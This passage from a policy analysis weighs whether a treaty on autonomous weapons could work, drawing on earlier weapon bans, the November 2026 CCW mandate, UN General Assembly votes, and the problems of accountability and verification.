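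The case for declarations is stronger when they are meant to spread good practice. All 30 countries then in NATO agreed on principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021, and the alliance later planned a certification standard. The European project to build a new combat aircraft system has an expert commission on responsible technology that advises it during development, when someone has to decide whether a weapon will have an off switch. Voluntary rules can also cover decision-support systems, which the campaign's two-tier treaty would leave out. The Political Declaration and the REAIM documents are among the few international texts with anything specific on software that proposes targets to an officer.

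The REAIM summits have so far led to more discussion of military AI, but not to binding law. The Netherlands and South Korea took the REAIM agenda to the UN General Assembly, which voted 167 to 5 in December 2025 to hold three days of informal exchanges on military AI. At those meetings, in Geneva in June 2026, most states wanted a permanent UN process. REAIM's members declined a chance to go further when an expert commission, set up after the first summit, recommended a legally binding agreement to keep human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Harjani and Liu found that Pathways to Action left this recommendation out, which did not surprise them, since nuclear-armed states do not want conditions on their arsenals.

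### Is existing law enough?

The United States, Russia and India say that existing humanitarian law should govern autonomous weapons, according to Just Security's *AI and the Future of Drone Warfare*. This is a more serious argument than the one for declarations, because that law is already binding, whether a person or a program chooses the target. States that take this view want the Group of Governmental Experts only to clarify how the present rules apply.

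Governments disagree about what the present rules require. Bruun and colleagues report that in the 2025 talks Austria, Pakistan and the ICRC argued that humanitarian law implicitly requires human control and judgement. The United States replied that these are useful guidance on how to comply, but not legal requirements. Under the American reading, but not the Austrian one, an army may use a weapon that nobody controls, provided the attack meets the other rules. A treaty could settle the point, and this disagreement is probably the best argument for having one. A commander has to judge an attack before it happens, and it is hard to see how anyone could do that for a weapon whose behaviour nobody can predict or limit. This is a problem for the view, which an American lawyer might take, that only the results of an attack should matter in law.

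GIGA also identifies a problem with the weapons reviews required by Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, in which states check that a new weapon can be used lawfully. If a weapon's software keeps learning in the field, the weapon may behave differently from how it did when lawyers approved it. The paper accepts that a review can work for software that stops learning before deployment. The argument therefore supports a ban on weapons that keep learning after deployment, which is close to what PAX proposes, but it does not undermine reviews of other weapons.

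GIGA stresses that armies have repeatedly broken existing law in Gaza, Ukraine and Sudan, and some would break a new treaty too. But a breach of a specific rule, such as a time limit, is easier to prove than a breach of a general one.

### Who answers when nobody was in control?

Binding rules would not automatically settle who is punished, or who pays, when a weapon kills the wrong people. In an article summarised in the Asser Institute's *AI Is killing autonomously. Time for new rules* (2026), institute researcher León Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that current proposals neglect weapons that operate without human control where nobody is watching. International criminal law depends on identifying a person who made a deliberate choice, and he thinks the soldier who makes one is becoming an "obsolete legal fiction".

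A drone with no link to its operators could mistake a family car for an army vehicle. The commander may not have meant to hit civilians, the programmer may not have known about the mission, and the manufacturer's product may have passed its tests. A state can owe reparation for unlawful acts by its forces even if no individual is guilty, but the family would first have to show that the attack broke the law, possibly without video or witnesses. Castellanos-Jankiewicz cites the Bakhmut test and an attack in Zaporizhzhia in which a Russian drone steered by an Nvidia chip killed three civilians. The Zaporizhzhia attack is more troubling because the dead were civilians, although the chip does not prove that the drone chose its target.

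The two-tier treaty would close part of this gap. If states made it a crime to use a banned weapon, a court could convict a commander for knowingly launching one, without proof that the commander intended to kill civilians. Users of regulated weapons would have to know what triggers an attack and set limits on it, so there would be someone to question. But a weapon can also fail when everyone has followed the rules, and the treaty would not help the family in the car in that case.

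Castellanos-Jankiewicz wants enforceable obligations for states that deploy unpredictable weapons and liability for the companies that develop them. Space law offers a rough precedent for the first. Under a 1972 convention, a state pays for damage that its space objects cause on the ground, whether or not it was at fault. With a similar rule for autonomous weapons, the families of civilians killed would not have to find a guilty person, and negotiators could add the rule to the accountability section already in the experts' draft. Company liability is more difficult because a chip maker may not know that its product is inside a drone, so it would be fairer to hold liable whoever built the targeting system.

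## Could a treaty work if the major military powers stayed out?

The United States, Russia and Israel oppose binding rules on autonomous weapons, and a treaty binds only the states that join it. PAX and Stop Killer Robots want one anyway because they expect it to influence governments that never sign. This is the usual strategy of humanitarian disarmament. Willing states agree on a clear ban without waiting for the major military powers, and the ban stigmatizes the weapon. Banks stop lending to its makers, some makers decide it is no longer worth producing, and treaty members object when their allies use it in joint operations. Eventually, even governments outside the treaty may give up the weapon because that is easier than continuing to defend it.

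A stigma depends on a public that already dislikes the weapon, and the campaign is well placed on this point. In a survey reported in Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026), 94 per cent of British respondents supported a treaty to control the use of AI weapons. But the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such rules, was behind the poll, and saying yes didn't commit respondents to anything. The record after earlier bans is a better test.

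### Mines, cluster bombs and nuclear weapons

In 1996, after the CCW had only tightened its restrictions on anti-personnel mines, Canada launched the talks that led to a ban. Norway did the same for cluster munitions after a CCW review conference failed in 2006 to agree on negotiations. A majority vote in the UN General Assembly led to the nuclear ban, whose negotiations Beenes attended for PAX.

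| Weapon banned | Year adopted | Members (approximate) | Outside the treaty | Recent withdrawals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-personnel mines | 1997 | 160 | United States, Russia, China, India | Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland, Poland |
| Cluster munitions | 2008 | 110 | United States, Russia, China, Ukraine | Lithuania |
| Nuclear weapons | 2017 | 75 | All nine nuclear-armed states | None |

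The mine ban is the campaign's best example of a treaty that worked without major military powers. More than 50 countries once made anti-personnel mines, and about a dozen still do or reserve the right to. Treaty members have destroyed over 55 million mines. Recorded casualties from mines and other explosive remnants fell from more than 9,000 in 1999 to about 3,500 in 2013. The United States never joined but almost stopped using the weapon. The treaty was only partly responsible for that, since the United States had suspended exports in 1992, five years before the treaty existed.

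Much of this progress depended on Europe being at peace. Russia has laid vast numbers of mines in Ukraine since 2022, the United States sent anti-personnel mines to Ukraine in late 2024, and recorded casualties that year were back above 6,000. The five countries that then left the treaty all border Russia or its ally Belarus. They may have hurried because of the exit clause. A state that is at war when its six months' notice runs out remains bound until the war ends, so a government that feared an invasion had to leave before it began.

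Members of the treaty banning cluster munitions have destroyed all the stocks they declared, about 1.5 million munitions, and none is known to have used the weapon since joining. The treaty also offers the clearest case of a producer changing its behaviour in a country that never joined. The American company Textron stopped making cluster munitions in 2016, saying that the political climate had made export approvals hard to obtain. The stigma helped end that production, but it did not stop Washington from shipping the army's old stocks to Ukraine from 2023, when its ally was in danger of losing the war.

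The nuclear ban has had the least effect. No nuclear-armed state has joined it or given up a warhead because of it. Don't Bank on the Bomb counted 301 financial institutions investing in nuclear weapon producers in its 2026 report, up from 260 a year earlier. The increase is awkward for the project, which Beenes worked on. Rearmament probably explains much of it, since governments are ordering more weapons and many European politicians now want banks to finance arms makers.

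Stigma seems to work best on weapons that armies can do without. Most generals in 1997 could imagine fighting without anti-personnel mines, but autonomous weapons are improving every year and armies are still finding uses for them. Pressure from investors is also weaker. Textron mainly makes aircraft and vehicles, so it could drop cluster bombs. Chips, cloud computing and recognition software are the core business of the firms PAX surveyed in 2019, and no pension fund is likely to sell its Microsoft shares because an army might put the company's software in a drone. With a treaty, investors would at least know which product is illegal. They could then avoid a specialist company that sells drones for hunting people, though this would be a narrower success than the one against cluster bombs.

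The 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons is a more encouraging precedent. The CCW's members adopted it before any army had fielded the weapons widely, and the United States, Russia and China all eventually joined. Autonomous weapons may still be at a similar stage. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press story, activists say that drones able to strike independently have appeared in a few conflicts but that armies have not deployed them widely. The comparison is limited, though, because blinding lasers offered armies little that rifles did not.

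### What the CCW decided in November 2026

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November with two proposed timetables for a treaty. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador chosen to chair the relevant committee, proposed 30 days over 2027 and 2028. A clear majority backed the slower plan early in the week, according to Løvold of Lex International, a group that favours a treaty.

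Russia blocked the agenda on the conference's first day in a dispute over the European Union's speaking rights. Tariq Rauf, a former International Atomic Energy Agency official, said in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) that the conference never formally adopted an agenda or rules of procedure and did all its work informally.

Delegates then weakened the mandate. By Thursday evening they had put its operative parts in square brackets, which mark wording still in dispute. On Friday the term "framework protocol" appeared, which Løvold says nobody seemed to understand. After midnight the majority offered an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements", and at about two in the morning the majority was ready to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions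 and restrictions". By half past three both had been removed, and the conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over the next two years.

This wording allows for a treaty but does not commit states to one. It is slightly stronger than the previous mandate, under which the experts were to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025). States have now asked for the instrument itself. According to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), the conference president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, said the work should establish which weapons the law of armed conflict forbids and which ones states can regulate. That sounds like the two-tier approach, except that his first category covers weapons that are already illegal.

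Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" while admitting that it might fall short. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations, but they will not have begun when he leaves office at the end of the year.

Before the conference, Stop Killer Robots had described a mandate without a specified outcome as "a meaningless waste of resources that states should reject". No state rejected it, although the consensus rule gave every supporter of a treaty the same veto as Russia. In 2011 about 50 states used that veto to stop a weak CCW protocol on cluster munitions that the United States wanted, but they already had a stronger treaty of their own to protect. This time supporters had no such treaty. During the last hours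 of the talks, Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said "we cannot leave the table with empty hands", according to The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026).

### Where else states could negotiate

The CCW is attractive because the major military powers belong to it. A protocol that the United States, Russia and China all accepted would restrain more weapons than one they ignored. But the CCW will still require consensus in 2028, and it last adopted a protocol in 2003, on clearing unexploded munitions after a war.

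The General Assembly can act by majority. All UN members vote on disarmament in its First Committee before they vote in the full Assembly, and the committee has adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons every autumn since 2023.

| First Committee vote | For | Against | Abstaining | Main point | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | The issue is urgent | For | Against |
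| 5 November 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Hold talks in New York, open to all states | For | Against |
| 6 November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Finish the draft elements, with a view to negotiations | Against | Against |
| 29 October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Advance to negotiations | Against | Against |

Support has barely moved while the request has become more demanding, which is good news for the campaign. The counts for the first three years come from the campaign's own reports, *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*, *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* and *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, and the fourth comes from Løvold. The full Assembly confirmed the 2025 resolution by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions, according to the official record of the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025).

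The 163 votes for the 2026 resolution overstate support for a treaty, because the resolution referred to "an instrument", which could be a set of guidelines. Halfway through the Review Conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that wanted a binding instrument. A treaty with 98 members would still be a respectable start, since the nuclear ban treaty has fewer.

Russia has voted no every time, and its delegates in Geneva reportedly said they had no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. The United States, which prefers voluntary guidelines, has voted no since 2025. Israel abstained in 2023 and 2024 but was one of the five states that voted no in 2026, along with Belarus, North Korea, Russia and the United States.

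China's position is less clear. It abstained in 2023, as Computer Weekly reported, and again in 2024, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024), and it was not among the opponents in 2026. It has said for years that it could accept a ban on fully autonomous weapons. But its papers for the CCW define such a weapon as one that nobody can switch off, that attacks indiscriminately and that teaches itself to exceed what people expected of it. A country could sign that ban and still build practically everything it was planning to, so China's signature would mean little without a broader definition.

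The Netherlands has worked for a result that everyone can accept. In 2022 it joined France, Germany and four other European states in proposing a version of the two-tier approach, and a Dutch diplomat chaired the experts from 2024 to 2026. When they finished in September, the foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, announced that 128 countries had agreed, as The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported. The Netherlands was not one of the seven countries that pushed for a treaty within a year, though neighbouring Belgium was. It may also hesitate to join a treaty that its most powerful ally rejects. It was the only NATO member to take part in the nuclear ban negotiations, and it cast the only vote against the final text.

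A General Assembly resolution is not binding, but the Assembly can convene negotiations and adopt the treaty they produce, as it did for the nuclear ban. The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 is a closer parallel. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked it at a conference that required consensus, and a few days later the Assembly adopted the same text by 154 votes to 3. But the big arms exporters had helped write that text.

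The remaining possibility is a separate process like the Canadian and Norwegian ones, in which the participants choose their own rules and a host government pays for much of the work. This would probably be the quickest option, and opponents could not weaken the text from within the negotiations. But small countries that lack the money for another round of meetings might find it harder to attend than talks in New York.

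Løvold thinks that states serious about the issue must now leave the CCW. Rauf expects them to wait and see what happens in 2027 and 2028. Waiting has some diplomatic value, since hesitant governments will find it easier to leave a forum that has plainly failed. But Norway held its first conference on cluster munitions only three months after the CCW failed to act on them. Supporters could use the two years to prepare a text in New York while the Geneva talks continue.

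### Would the states that held back lose out?

Armies that give up a useful weapon while their enemies keep it may lose soldiers or even the war. Governments near Russia take this risk seriously. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Ukraine all abstained on the 2024 resolution, and the first four have since left the mine ban. Electronic jamming gives armies another reason to want autonomous weapons, because it can cut the link between a drone and its pilot, and a drone that finds its own target can continue without that link.

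A state that joined the campaign's treaty would mainly have to give up autonomous attacks on infantry. That would be a real loss for a small army facing a large one, but there are substitutes. Both sides in Ukraine fly drones controlled through a thin fibre-optic cable, which jamming cannot affect, so the pilot stays in control until impact. However, the cable limits the drone's range and can snag.

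Campaigners also reply that an arms race would leave everyone worse off, because each army would feel obliged to give people less time to decide if the other side had done so. This is a good argument for a treaty that includes the rivals but a weaker one for a treaty without them, since Poland's restraint would not slow Russia. Human Rights Watch pointed out that many of the states that abstained or voted no in 2024 had been investing heavily in military AI. This casts doubt on their motives, but a government can invest in a weapon and also have good reason to fear its neighbour.

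Alliances are a smaller obstacle. The cluster munitions treaty allows members to fight alongside countries that still use the weapon. Negotiators could copy that clause so that the Netherlands could join and still operate with American forces, though this would somewhat weaken the stigma against autonomous weapons.

### Inspecting software

A remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one can be the same aircraft with different software. Few armies would let foreign inspectors read their targeting code, and even an inspector who found only permitted software could not know what the army would install later.

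Supporters of a treaty can answer that the mine and cluster munitions bans have no permanent inspection body either. Members declare their stocks, and journalists, deminers and researchers report violations. But that system works because anyone with some training can identify a mine or a cluster bomb from its remains. A drone's wreckage will rarely show whether a person chose the target. The reported test near Bakhmut is still unconfirmed, even though the drone maker has talked about it openly. A government that wanted to hide such an attack could say that a pilot had been in control.

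The difficulty of proving violations weakens the stigma strategy more than the absence of the great powers does, because it is hard to shame a government without proof. The 1972 convention banning biological weapons, for example, has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme after joining it.

To help investigate violations, a treaty could require armies to log who activated a weapon, what targets and limits that person set, and what the sensors detected, and to produce the log after a credible accusation. Members with honest military prosecutors would probably comply. A log from a government determined to cheat would be weak evidence, but large-scale cheating would be harder to hide than a single attack because thousands of operators, engineers and suppliers would know about it, and some would talk.

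### Cheap drones in other hands

The last worry is that autonomous weapons will spread no matter what governments sign. Drones are cheap, many of their parts are civilian, and target recognition software is easy to copy. Deen cites a UN report that drone attacks in Sudan killed at least 19 people, 10 of them children, in a single weekend. The report shows how easily armed drones reach a civil war, though nothing in it suggests that these drones chose their own targets. Adding the software is a small step for a group that already has armed drones.

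Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, sees the danger that autonomous weapons will become widely accessible as a reason to agree on a treaty quickly. His argument is reasonable for the more capable systems, because the companies that make them still need export licences, bank accounts and insurance. Treaty members could ban exports of these systems and prosecute dealers who evaded the rules. A treaty would do much less to stop a workshop from adding free software to a hobby drone. Armed groups still make their own mines decades after the mine ban, although around 50 groups have promised the Swiss organisation Geneva Call not to use them.

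Alexander Blanchard, who studies military AI at the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, has argued against treating a treaty as the only choice. These objections give that view some force, since a government can tighten its export controls, test its weapons more strictly or write time and area limits into its own military manuals without waiting for the Geneva talks. Campaigners fear that such measures will become an excuse for doing nothing else, as their reaction to the November mandate showed. A government can avoid this by adopting the measures while it continues to press for a treaty. The Netherlands could require a log of every autonomous attack in its next drone contract, and its diplomats would then have a tested measure to propose when the talks resume in 2027.
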